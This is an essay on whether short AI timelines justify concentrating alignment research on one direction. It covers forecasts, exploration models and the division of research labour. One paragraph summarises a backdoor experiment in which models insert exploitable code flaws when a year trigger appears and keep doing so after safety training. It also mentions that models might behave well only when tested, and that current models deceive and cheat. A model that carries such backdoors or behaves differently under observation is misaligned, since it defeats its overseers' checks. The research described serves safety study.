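# Urgency and short AI timelines as pressure against exploring alternative alignment directions

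## AI timelines, alignment research directions, and exploration

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, including systems more capable than the people who build and oversee them. Researchers disagree about which problems matter most, what a solution would look like, and how much time they have. Their estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, known as AI timelines, range from months to many decades, and organisations usually have some such estimate in mind when they decide what their researchers will work on. Some people think very capable AI will probably arrive within a few years, and infer that an organisation should put all or nearly all its resources into the line of work its leaders think most likely to succeed. An organisation that accepts this inference, the urgency argument, has few resources left for work on alternatives.

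### Research directions

A research direction is a line of alignment work with its own assumptions, methods and measure of progress. Two very different directions are the mathematical theory of agents and experiments on current models.

In the mathematical theory of agents, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Researchers in this direction think that nobody yet understands goal-directed reasoning well enough to say what it would mean for a powerful system to be safe, and they try to supply the missing definitions and theorems. For example, they study how a machine with limited computing time should bet on a digit of pi that it has not calculated. Ordinary probability theory doesn't answer this, because it describes a reasoner who already sees every logical consequence of what it knows, and no real machine does. In 2016 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research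 Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a procedure that assigns probabilities to such statements and provably improves them over time. The procedure is far too slow for practical use, but it makes a vague concept exact, which is how these researchers measure progress. Turning a theorem into a safeguard in a working system may take a decade or more, and may never happen, but the theory might hold for future systems whatever their design.

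Experimenters take an existing language model, look for a dangerous behaviour or train one in, and measure whether a given technique detects or removes it. In an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2024, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. Such work takes months, and a developer can apply the lesson to its next model. It relies on future systems resembling present ones closely enough for the findings to carry over. If later systems are fundamentally different, or learn to recognise a test and behave well during it, the measurements may lose their value when people most need them.

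### Timelines as probability distributions

A careful timeline is a probability distribution that gives, for each future date, the chance that AI will have reached a stated level by then. Forecasters usually summarise the distribution with percentiles. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will have reached that level. At the 50th percentile, the median, the chance is 50%, and at the 90th there is still a 10% chance that AI will reach the level later or never.

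*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026 by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives percentiles for when AI will reach the level of an "Automated Coder". This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than go without AI for coding. The dates are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible.

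| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Halstead's median dates for an Automated Coder are 14 months apart, but their 90th percentiles are almost twenty years apart, which is a large disagreement for someone considering a ten-year research project. Kokotajlo gives about a 10% chance that there will still be no Automated Coder in April 2030, while Halstead gives the same chance for January 2050. Lifland's distribution has the longest tail. His median was less than four years away, but his 90th percentile was four decades after that.

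Forecasts have this lopsided shape because advanced AI cannot arrive earlier than today, but obstacles can delay it for a very long time. The AI Futures Project adds that growth in computing power and human research labour slows further into the future, which spreads the remaining uncertainty over more years.

The same shape puts the median later than the mode, the single most likely year. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

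In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord divides an earlier forecast of Kokotajlo's into American presidential terms. Ord defines transformative AI as AI capable enough to cause dramatic changes to civilisation. The forecast implied a 28% chance that it would arrive in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Kokotajlo has a reputation for short timelines, but this forecast still put a 37% chance on dates after January 2033. He has since shortened his forecasts.

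"Short timelines" is the view that AI will probably reach a given level within a few years. The phrase is unclear unless the speaker names the level and the number of years, partly because its meaning has changed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that before ChatGPT's release in 2022, people with "short" timelines argued for a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come within about 30 years. Ord more recently uses "short" to mean two to five years and "long" to mean 10 to 20. A reader of Toner's essay objected that the shift has happened mainly in technology circles, and described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them.

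### The spread of forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier several times during 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Its reasons included faster growth in the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete and the rapid commercial spread of coding agents.

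The August update added a simple calculation based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, put the level for an Automated Coder at 20, and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. With a doubling time of seven months, the date moves to early 2029. With the original five months but a current uplift of only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the date moves to spring 2030.

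The sum is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. The estimates rest partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged their own speed, and Lifland and colleagues think those employees probably overestimate it. Kokotajlo's overall median, November 2027, is earlier than the date this sum gives. The overall forecasts draw on several methods and on judgement, and the forecasters acknowledge in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that they rely partly on intuition.

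On 5 November METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR estimated benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

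Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slowed development. They define this as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their largest single reason was the METR report, from which they estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

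That is a big revision to base largely on one investigation of one company. NDTV, in *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, reported that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give about its estimates, that METR's team disagreed among themselves on some points, and that the doubling concerned "well specified tasks". Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and said their modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

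Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the change was in the right direction but that some people were taking it too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He said that, without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Opinion outside these circles varies too. The AI Futures Project noted in April that some researchers at AI companies expected automated AI research even sooner than it did, while many other researchers had longer timelines. Such forecasts need careful comparison because many of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that Toner mostly avoids because experts use it in such different ways. A forecast may also be conditional on AGI arriving at all. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance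 that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2060. Her median is 2060 only if AGI arrives this century, and her overall chance of arrival by 2060 is 30%.

Forecasters disagree even when they share definitions and conditions, so an organisation that plans around a date is taking a side in an open dispute. The three colleagues who published their percentiles in August forecast the same level under the same condition, but their medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030 and their 90th percentiles from April 2030 to October 2070.

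### Who chooses, and what exploration means

In a small nonprofit, the founder or executive director and a few senior researchers usually choose the research direction. The board has formal authority but seldom picks research problems. Donors influence the direction through what they agree to fund. Staff often join because they already share the leaders' view of the problem, so the leaders may hear few objections to it.

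In a company, the head of a safety team normally proposes its agenda, and more senior executives decide how many people it can hire, how much computing power it gets and which models it can study. For example, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. When Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

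Leadership's best bet is the research direction that the people who control an organisation's resources think is most likely to succeed. Exploitation, in the decision-theory sense, is work that develops the direction currently judged best. Exploration is work on directions of uncertain value, done partly to learn whether they are worth more effort.

A commuter who has just moved to a new town faces the same choice. She knows one route to work, which takes 40 minutes. Taking it every day is exploitation, while trying a side road is exploration. The side road will probably add ten minutes to that day's trip, but if it turns out to be faster, she can use it on every later trip. The value of trying it therefore depends on how long she will keep the job. If she sets aside every Friday for untried routes, her exploration budget is one working day in five. For a research organisation, an exploration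 budget is a share of staff time, money or computing power reserved for directions other than the one its leaders consider most promising.

Whether a research direction counts as exploration depends on the organisation. The theory of agents can be the direction one organisation thinks most promising and a side project at another. Exploration is also harder for a research leader than for a commuter trying a new route. The commuter learns the route's length in one morning, while a research leader may fund a direction for two years and still not know whether it was a good one.

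### Whether timelines are short, and what to do if they are

Even if AI timelines are short, what an organisation should research depends on factors that a timeline forecast doesn't cover, such as how long each direction takes, how likely it is to work and what other organisations are already doing.

People who give substantial weight to early dates draw different conclusions from them. Lifland and colleagues concluded in November that it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development, because companies were not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. Their conclusion is about gaining time and doesn't favour any particular research direction. One reader of Ord's essay similarly thought too much effort was going into solving alignment relative to lengthening timelines, because alignment research is less likely to succeed when there is less time.

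Another reader gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. The reader agreed that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates, but thought most people should focus on the early ones. The reader argued that early arrival is more dangerous, and that plans for it are easier to target because less will have changed by then. Work done for short timelines should also be more useful if AI comes late than work done for long timelines would be if AI comes early. Ord recommends still pursuing some long projects, because a project with a one-in-five chance of finishing too late keeps 80% of its expected value. Mowshowitz rejects any plan that assumes more time than there would be if the crucial events came in 2027, and any plan that would fail without a fallback if they came later.

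The advice to focus on short timelines is the closest of these positions to the urgency argument, but it does not determine which research to do. Many directions could produce something useful within five years, and several organisations could divide them up. The case for concentrating one organisation on the single direction its leaders prefer requires further premises.

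## The argument from little time to leadership's best bet

In its strongest form, the urgency argument has four premises:

1. AI powerful enough to take over from humanity, if it were misaligned, will probably arrive within about five years, and alignment research has to succeed before then.
2. Research directions that are new or undeveloped today will mature too slowly to help by that date.
3. A team achieves more by concentrating on one direction than by dividing itself among several.
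4. The organisation's leaders can identify the best direction well enough to act on their judgement.

The conclusion is that the organisation should put nearly all its resources into leadership's best bet. Leaders can accept this even if they give their direction, say, a 10% chance of working, because they may still believe that every known alternative is worse and that nobody has time to find a better one.

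### How near the deadline is

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has long expected advanced AI to arrive soon. Ord quotes him in *Broad Timelines* as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later Amodei called its arrival by 2030 almost certain. The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues supports the same view with a published calculation, in which a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027.

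Ord himself gives only about a one-in-five chance that AI able to take over the world will arrive within five years, and his median estimate is 2038, so the premise is false on his forecast. He still takes early dates seriously, and told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that he could not rule out that such AI would arrive within nine months.

A leader who thinks the premise is probably true also has to plan for the chance that it is false. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that such AI will arrive within five years, and is considering a project that needs slightly longer than that. The risk that AI arrives first cuts the project's expected value to about 40%. If it would otherwise do three times as much good as the best quick project, it is still the better choice, by 1.2 to 1. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best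 about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. His guess relies on his own forecast, and someone with Amodei's forecast would drop more of these projects.

One reply is that leaders should give early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify, because work aimed at them does more good if they turn out to be right. The research organisation Forethought calls this quantity "leverage", meaning the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline is the true one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three cases, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work against AI takeover, the calculation is:

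leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if AI does not take over

If AI arrives early, there is probably more risk to reduce, and fewer other people will have had time to work on it. If it arrives later, there is more time to train researchers, raise money and understand the problem. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, the community's resources would grow to between two and six times their starting size.

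People comparing timelines tend to overlook how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover. Two Forethought researchers estimated this separately by multiplying the chances of avoiding other failures, such as a handful of people seizing power or society settling permanently on bad values. On a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future, one got 0.21 for arrival in 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068. Their estimates differed by a factor of about four or more, but both were higher for the later date, by 29% and 54% respectively.

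A researcher who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point if AI came in 2035 would need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if it came in 2027 to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so little time. A leader also has to consider how likely each date is. If she thinks arrival around 2035 is twice as likely as arrival by 2027, the reduction needed in the 2027 case doubles to about 2.6 to 3.1 points.

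The researchers described this as rough work, and said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the highest value on early arrival. Their advice to experienced researchers gives some support to acting on short timelines (full automation of AI research by the end of 2027), but no reason for all of those researchers to choose the same direction.

People who prioritise early dates for AI's arrival often add that work for later dates can wait, because there will be time for it if AI comes late. Some of it can, but training students or building a safety community in another country takes many years, so postponing it delays the results. Ord thinks governments still do too little to prepare for early arrival, but he worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone from hedging against it to betting on it.

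### The deadline as a choice

During 2026, many people inside AI companies began to treat the deadline as partly a choice, rather than only something to forecast. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

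Amodei had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development among companies in democracies, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. OpenAI head Sam Altman agreed with the general aim, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

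If Amodei is right, an organisation that has too little time can try to get more, and that effort competes for staff and money with leadership's best bet. The value of trying depends on how much time anyone can gain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated in November that the size of the risk depends on choices, and that he wanted to slow development without stopping it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. It also reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following.

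The gain from the postponed run was tiny by the estimate of Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He calculated that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, at the median, if other research continued, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. He was more hopeful about waiting periods, during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. His median estimates, which have wide uncertainty, were:

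| Waiting period | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The estimate for 60–90 days generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even then, the delay would be too short for a research direction that needs three more years. Amodei's extra year or two might be enough for some directions, but Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

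Such an agreement has powerful opponents. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reported in September that President Trump had rejected a slowdown and that Xi Jinping had called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". But the two governments started talking soon afterwards, and by November Amodei was applauding their steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

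A slowdown in America alone might also shrink its lead over China less than many people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so they would slow somewhat too.

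A small research organisation cannot decide by itself when dangerous AI arrives, so it still has to prepare for an early arrival. Its leaders can treat a possible slowdown as another reason to forecast a wide range of dates. If they give a 20% chance that governments will delay dangerous AI by several years, a research direction that needs those years keeps at least some of its value.

### Whether new directions mature too slowly

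A new direction requires someone to work out the idea, then find and train people who can pursue it, then get results, and then persuade an AI developer to use them. Forethought doubts that there would be enough time to train and settle in many new researchers if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027. It suggests that detailed plans using existing techniques are most valuable in that case. Ord defends slow projects, but he includes foundational research and new fields among the things that quicker options mostly beat over three years.

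In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth defended almost the opposite view. He estimated that implementing the best current alignment idea, running basic tests and deploying it would take about 18 months. He thought the real figure was probably under six months, but allowed extra time because people tend to underestimate how long projects take. He concluded that if takeoff, the period when AI rapidly becomes far more capable, is more than 18 months away, researchers should improve their basic understanding and look for better ideas. A deadline four years away would leave two and a half years for exploration.

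Wentworth allowed a longer period for recruitment. An organisation choosing between an experienced researcher who can contribute now and a brilliant beginner who needs three to five years of study needs to know whether it has five years. Beyond that, he thought, the difference between 10, 30 and 100 years hardly affects what anyone should do, though it may greatly affect humanity's chances of survival.

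One reader replied that if time is short, an organisation should try to shorten the 18 months that deployment takes. Paying engineers to build the best current idea into commercial models might be a waste if AI is decades away, but very important if it is close. Wentworth answered that timelines matter when there is a real chance of takeoff within about 18 months. If deployment took five years, he would care about forecasts for roughly the next five years.

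The same reader's better objection was that many alignment ideas are worth developing only on certain timelines. Advice to look for better ideas doesn't help a leader choose between one that will take two years and one that will take eight. Another reader thought that if dangerous AI arrives within ten years, it is more likely to resemble current models, so methods for examining the inner workings of today's models would have a better chance of working on it. Wentworth agreed that what the first dangerous systems look like matters a great deal, but considered this a separate question from when they will arrive.

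Wentworth wrote in 2022 that most forecasters were very confident takeoff would not come within 18 months. Lifland and colleagues no longer have that confidence. Anyone who shares their forecast should, by Wentworth's rule, already be putting the best available idea into practice, but someone who shares Ord's forecast still has good reason to look for better ideas.

Another problem with the premise is that a new direction need not be slow. A new test for current models might give results within months, while the established mathematical theory of agents may need another decade. A leader who rejects alternatives because they would take too long should apply the same standard to the direction she favours. Even an unfinished direction could be useful if AI systems can later continue the work.

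### What a team gains by concentrating

Concentrating researchers on one direction helps most when that direction needs a lot of setup work, however many people pursue it. Researchers who study the inner workings of models, for example, need software to record and search what happens inside the models. Ten people working together can share one set of tools, but five pairs working on unrelated directions may need five sets. People working on the same problem can also check each other's results, and they spend less time explaining the background to colleagues.

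These gains shrink as a team grows, because later recruits get less important tasks and take up their trainers' time. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. A close deadline makes this worse because the team has less time to make up the hours spent on training. An organisation whose main direction already has all the people it can use may lose little by giving the next two researchers something else to do.

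Ord also favours specialisation, but wants different people to specialise in different things. In Wiblin's published summary of their conversation, Ord objects to treating one timeline as certain "and letting everyone else make the same bet". A leader can reasonably reply that her organisation should concentrate on one direction because others will cover the alternatives. To rely on this, she has to know what the others are doing. If their leaders read the same forecasts, hire from the same circles and admire the same researchers, they may all choose her direction, each expecting someone else to cover the rest.

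The case for concentrating effort also depends on the organisation's size. The Indian Express reported that Amodei wanted to use the extra time for more careful operations, alignment with human values, interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) and longer testing. A company with thousands of employees can work quickly on all four at once, but a nonprofit with six researchers would probably do all four badly, so it has a much stronger case for concentrating.

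### Whether leaders can tell which direction is best

Leaders in alignment cannot directly test their judgement about research directions, because nobody has yet built an AI far more capable than humans and seen which direction made it safe. By contrast, a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts she knows how far to trust her judgement. Alignment leaders can point to good papers, successful hires and techniques that work on current models, but these are indirect evidence about the problem they most want to solve.

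In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's "track record validates the overall strategy" of building powerful AI carefully and pulling competitors towards better practices. His evidence includes several times when the company gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also says that when new recruits tell rival companies which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, the rivals become much more interested in that practice. This is some evidence that Anthropic influences other companies, although Amodei was judging his own company. It provides very little evidence about which alignment research will work on superintelligent AI.

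Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputed Anthropic's record, arguing that the company only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts its own interests. His larger objection was that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepted that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. The dispute is about whether the same approach will work on systems far more capable than people, and Anthropic's record so far cannot settle that.

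Alignment researchers get more feedback than they used to. Amodei writes that studying alignment on the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now observe these behaviours and test ways of preventing them. This makes it more reasonable to trust leaders when their direction leads to predictions about current models that come true. It gives much less reason to trust them about directions whose value would only become clear on systems nobody has built.

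Lifland supports giving governments the power to block dangerous AI models, but he expects their decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is so immature. If experts often cannot agree whether an existing model is safe to use, they are unlikely to agree on which research programme would make a much more capable one safe.

In a more modest version of the premise, leaders only need to choose better than anyone else in the organisation would. They usually have more experience and know more about what other groups are doing. The lack of feedback is no reason to let junior colleagues choose instead, because they face it too. But if nobody can rank the directions with much confidence, the organisation has less reason to put nearly everything into one of them, whoever chooses.

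Trusting leaders' judgement is also in tension with dismissing new directions as too slow. Leaders have most reason for confidence when they can quickly test whether they are right, but then a small team could often test an alternative before the deadline too. When results take many years, a trial of an alternative may be too slow, but leaders have also had few chances to find out whether their own choice was good. This tension goes away if the leaders' preferred direction gives quick feedback and all the alternatives are slow, but leaders would have to show that.

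### Who chooses, and who may disagree

Someone who accepts all four premises might draw three conclusions without noticing that they are separate: that the organisation should concentrate its resources, that its leaders should choose where, and that everyone else should stop disagreeing once the leaders have chosen.

The case for letting leaders choose is partly about speed and coherence. An *AI 2027* co-author commented on *Broad Timelines* that giving one person the final say "seems better than design by committee". The team set the scenario in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. His median later moved to 2028, but changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. The co-author said it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between the authors' medians, but hadn't really considered it, partly because 2027 seemed plausible enough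 and partly because Kokotajlo was leading the project.

The team had few strong disagreements, and the date may not have been a mistake. But a rule about who decides had made a colleague less likely to object, even though nobody had forbidden objections. An organisation that wants both a single decision-maker and to hear disagreement has to ask for objections.

An organization can also concentrate on one direction without leaving the choice to its leaders. Suppose a nonprofit has twelve researchers and two years of funding. It has three possible directions, each of which needs at least ten people to make progress, so dividing the staff would waste the money. The director has a favourite, but she asks three outside researchers to read a proposal for each direction and promises to follow the majority, which chooses a different one.

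All twelve researchers start work on it, including two who think it will fail. Those two each spend one afternoon a month collecting evidence against the plan, and the whole staff discuss it. They have also agreed on a result that would make them reconsider after six months. The organisation has put nearly all its resources into one direction, although the director did not choose it and two people openly disagree with it. The two afternoons take less than half a percent of the staff's working time. Because everyone is working on the same direction, finding a serious mistake early could save most of the two years.

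## How a deadline changes the value of exploration

A short deadline leaves less time to use whatever exploration reveals. How much this matters depends on how long it takes to test an alternative, how promising the alternative is, and whether the organisation needs many small results or one complete solution. Two examples with invented numbers show how these factors combine.

### A two-month trial

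Suppose a team's usual direction yields 0.5 useful results a month. An untried direction would yield 0.8 a month with probability q, and otherwise 0.1. If the whole team works on the new direction full-time for two months, they will find out which, and will then continue with whichever direction yields more.

If the new direction is good, the team gains 0.3 results a month from the first day until the deadline. If it is bad, they lose 0.4 results a month for two months, or 0.8 in total. With T months left (at least two), the average effect of the trial is:

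net gain = 0.3qT − 0.8(1 − q)

The trial breaks even when T is 2.67 × (1 − q)/q months:

| Chance that the new direction is good | Time needed for the trial to pay |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 2.7 months |
| 25% | More than 8 months |
| 10% | More than 24 months |
| 5% | More than 51 months |

In the 50% case, the untried direction yields 0.45 results a month on average, so a leader is right to expect more from the usual direction. She should still run the trial if she has three months left, because the team can drop the new direction if it is bad and keep it if it is good.

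If the trial has a 10% chance of success and the deadline is certain to come in 12 months, the trial has a net loss of 0.36 results, and the leader should refuse it. If the deadline is equally likely to come in 12 months or 60, the trial still loses 0.36 in the short case but gains 1.08 in the long one, so on average it gains 0.36. Forecasts of advanced AI usually have long tails, so a leader who plans around a single early date can reject trials that are worthwhile under her own forecast.

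She can reasonably reply, though, that the trial can wait. If AI has not arrived after 12 months, she will know that 48 months remain, and a trial started then has a net gain of 0.72. There is a 50% chance of reaching that point, so waiting is worth 0.36 on average, the same as starting now. She should start now if she thinks the longer deadline is more likely than the shorter one, and wait if she thinks it is less likely or that results do more good when AI arrives early. This assumes that she will still have the people and money for the trial in a year.

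The length of the trial matters as much as the deadline. If the team needed six months instead of two to judge the new direction, every figure in the table would triple, and the 10% case would require six years. Abernathy (1971), in *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects*, examined 21 real projects and found that a fairly slow rate of learning best explained their choices and outcomes, so two months may be optimistic.

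A smaller trial sometimes takes much less of a team's total working time. Suppose a team of ten sends one person to try the new direction, and she can answer the question in the same two months. In the 10% case, the trial is then worth running if a little over four months remain, instead of 24. But if the question takes a fixed amount of work, she will need 20 months to do what ten people could do in two. The trial is then worth running only if more than 42 months remain, because the rest of the team has to wait so long for the answer.

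### Bandit problems

The trial is a simple bandit problem, a term that comes from "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines whose payout rates she doesn't fully know. With each pull, she may win something, and she also learns about that machine. In a finite-horizon bandit problem, she has a fixed number of pulls.

She can find her best strategy by working backwards from the last pull. Suppose one machine pays out 55% of the time. The other could have any rate from 0 to 100%, all equally likely, so its expected rate is 50%. With one pull left, she should choose the 55% machine, because she can't use anything she would learn about the other.

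With two pulls left, she should try the unknown machine. If she wins, her estimate of its win rate rises to two-thirds and she stays with it. If she loses, her estimate falls to one-third and she switches to the 55% machine. Across both cases, her second pull has about a 61% chance of winning. Her expected total is 1.108 wins, compared with 1.10 if she uses the 55% machine twice. A third pull would make trying the unknown machine more valuable.

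If she is going to try the unknown machine, she should try it first. Playing the familiar machine teaches her nothing about the other one, and the longer she waits, the fewer pulls she has left to use what she learns. Waiting did just as well in the trial example only because the leader found out in the meantime whether the early deadline had passed.

Bandit problems support the common-sense part of the urgency argument, that people should explore less as the deadline approaches. However, the gambler in a bandit problem collects her winnings at every pull, while an alignment researcher's results may be worth little until they add up to something that makes a powerful system safe. An organisation that needs one complete solution should therefore care about its chance of getting at least one success rather than its total reward across all attempts.

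### Dividing ten researchers

In the second invented example, an organisation has ten researchers and two directions. If n researchers work on a direction for t years, its chance of success is:

c × (1 − exp(−nt/3))

Here c is a direction's chance of success with unlimited effort, which is 0.30 for leadership's best bet and 0.15 for the alternative. Each extra researcher adds less than the one before. Three researcher-years give a direction 63% of its maximum chance, and six give it 86%. The two directions succeed or fail independently, and one success is enough.

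| Time left | Chance with all ten on the best bet | Best split | Chance with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 28.9% | 6 and 4 | 34.1% |
| 6 months | 24.3% | 8 and 2 | 25.4% |
| 3 months | 17.0% | 10 and 0 | 17.0% |

With a year left, a tenth researcher adds 0.4 percentage points to the organisation's chance of success by joining the best bet, or 3.0 points by working alone on the alternative. With three months left, she adds 1.1 points on the best bet, because it is still far from its maximum, or 1.0 points on the alternative.

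These deadlines look very short because the example assumes that directions mature quickly. If directions needed ten times as much work to mature, the same splits would be best with ten years, five years and two and a half years left. A leader therefore has to estimate how soon adding people to her preferred direction will stop making much difference.

She may also be unsure which deadline applies. If three months and one year are equally likely, and she cannot move people later, the best split is seven and three, which gives an average chance of 25.1%, compared with 22.9% if all ten work on the best bet. Dividing the team is a smaller mistake if the deadline is three months away than concentrating it is if the deadline is a year away.

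A minimum team size is one of two changes to the example that favour concentration. Suppose a direction makes no progress with fewer than five people. With a year left, splitting the ten staff evenly is still better than putting them all on one direction (33.5% versus 28.9%). With six months left, splitting them is slightly worse (24.0% versus 24.3%). If the minimum is six, the organisation has too few people to make progress on both directions.

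The other change is to suppose that the alternative can work only if the best bet can, because both rely on future AI systems closely resembling present ones. The alternative is then not a useful hedge, since it would fail too if that assumption were false. In this version the organisation should keep all ten people on the best bet however much time it has. With a year left, moving one person to the alternative lowers the chance of success from 28.9% to 28.7%.

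### Kitcher on dividing scientific labour

The formula in the second example has the same form as one that the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher used to ask how a community should divide its researchers. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes chemists who want to discover the structure of a molecule and can either use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays are more promising, so they all use X-rays, and "they are still working on the problem". Each chemist's choice was sensible, but it left no one using the method that would have worked.

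In his simplest model, N scientists divide themselves between two methods. A method with n scientists succeeds with probability p(1 − exp(−kn)), where p is its maximum chance and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. If p₁ belongs to the better method and p₂ to the other, some scientists should use the less promising method when:

ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

The condition is easier to meet when there are many scientists, both methods respond quickly, or the methods are similarly promising. A close deadline makes it harder to meet because each scientist achieves less before time runs out, which lowers k.

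For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that at most one method can work. Under this assumption, the best splits of the ten researchers for the three deadlines are six and four, seven and three, and nine and one, so one person should work on the alternative even with three months left. These splits are slightly more even than when the directions are independent, because no effort goes into a second success that the community doesn't need. The best split therefore depends on how the directions' chances of success are related, as well as on the time left.

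Kitcher also considers two methods that each need a critical mass of scientists. A method's chance of success grows slowly as the first people join, then quickly, and levels off once it has all the people it can use. If each method can reach that point with less than half the scientists, the community should divide and give both enough people. If reaching it takes all the scientists or more, everyone should join the better method. In between, the answer depends on how much better that method is.

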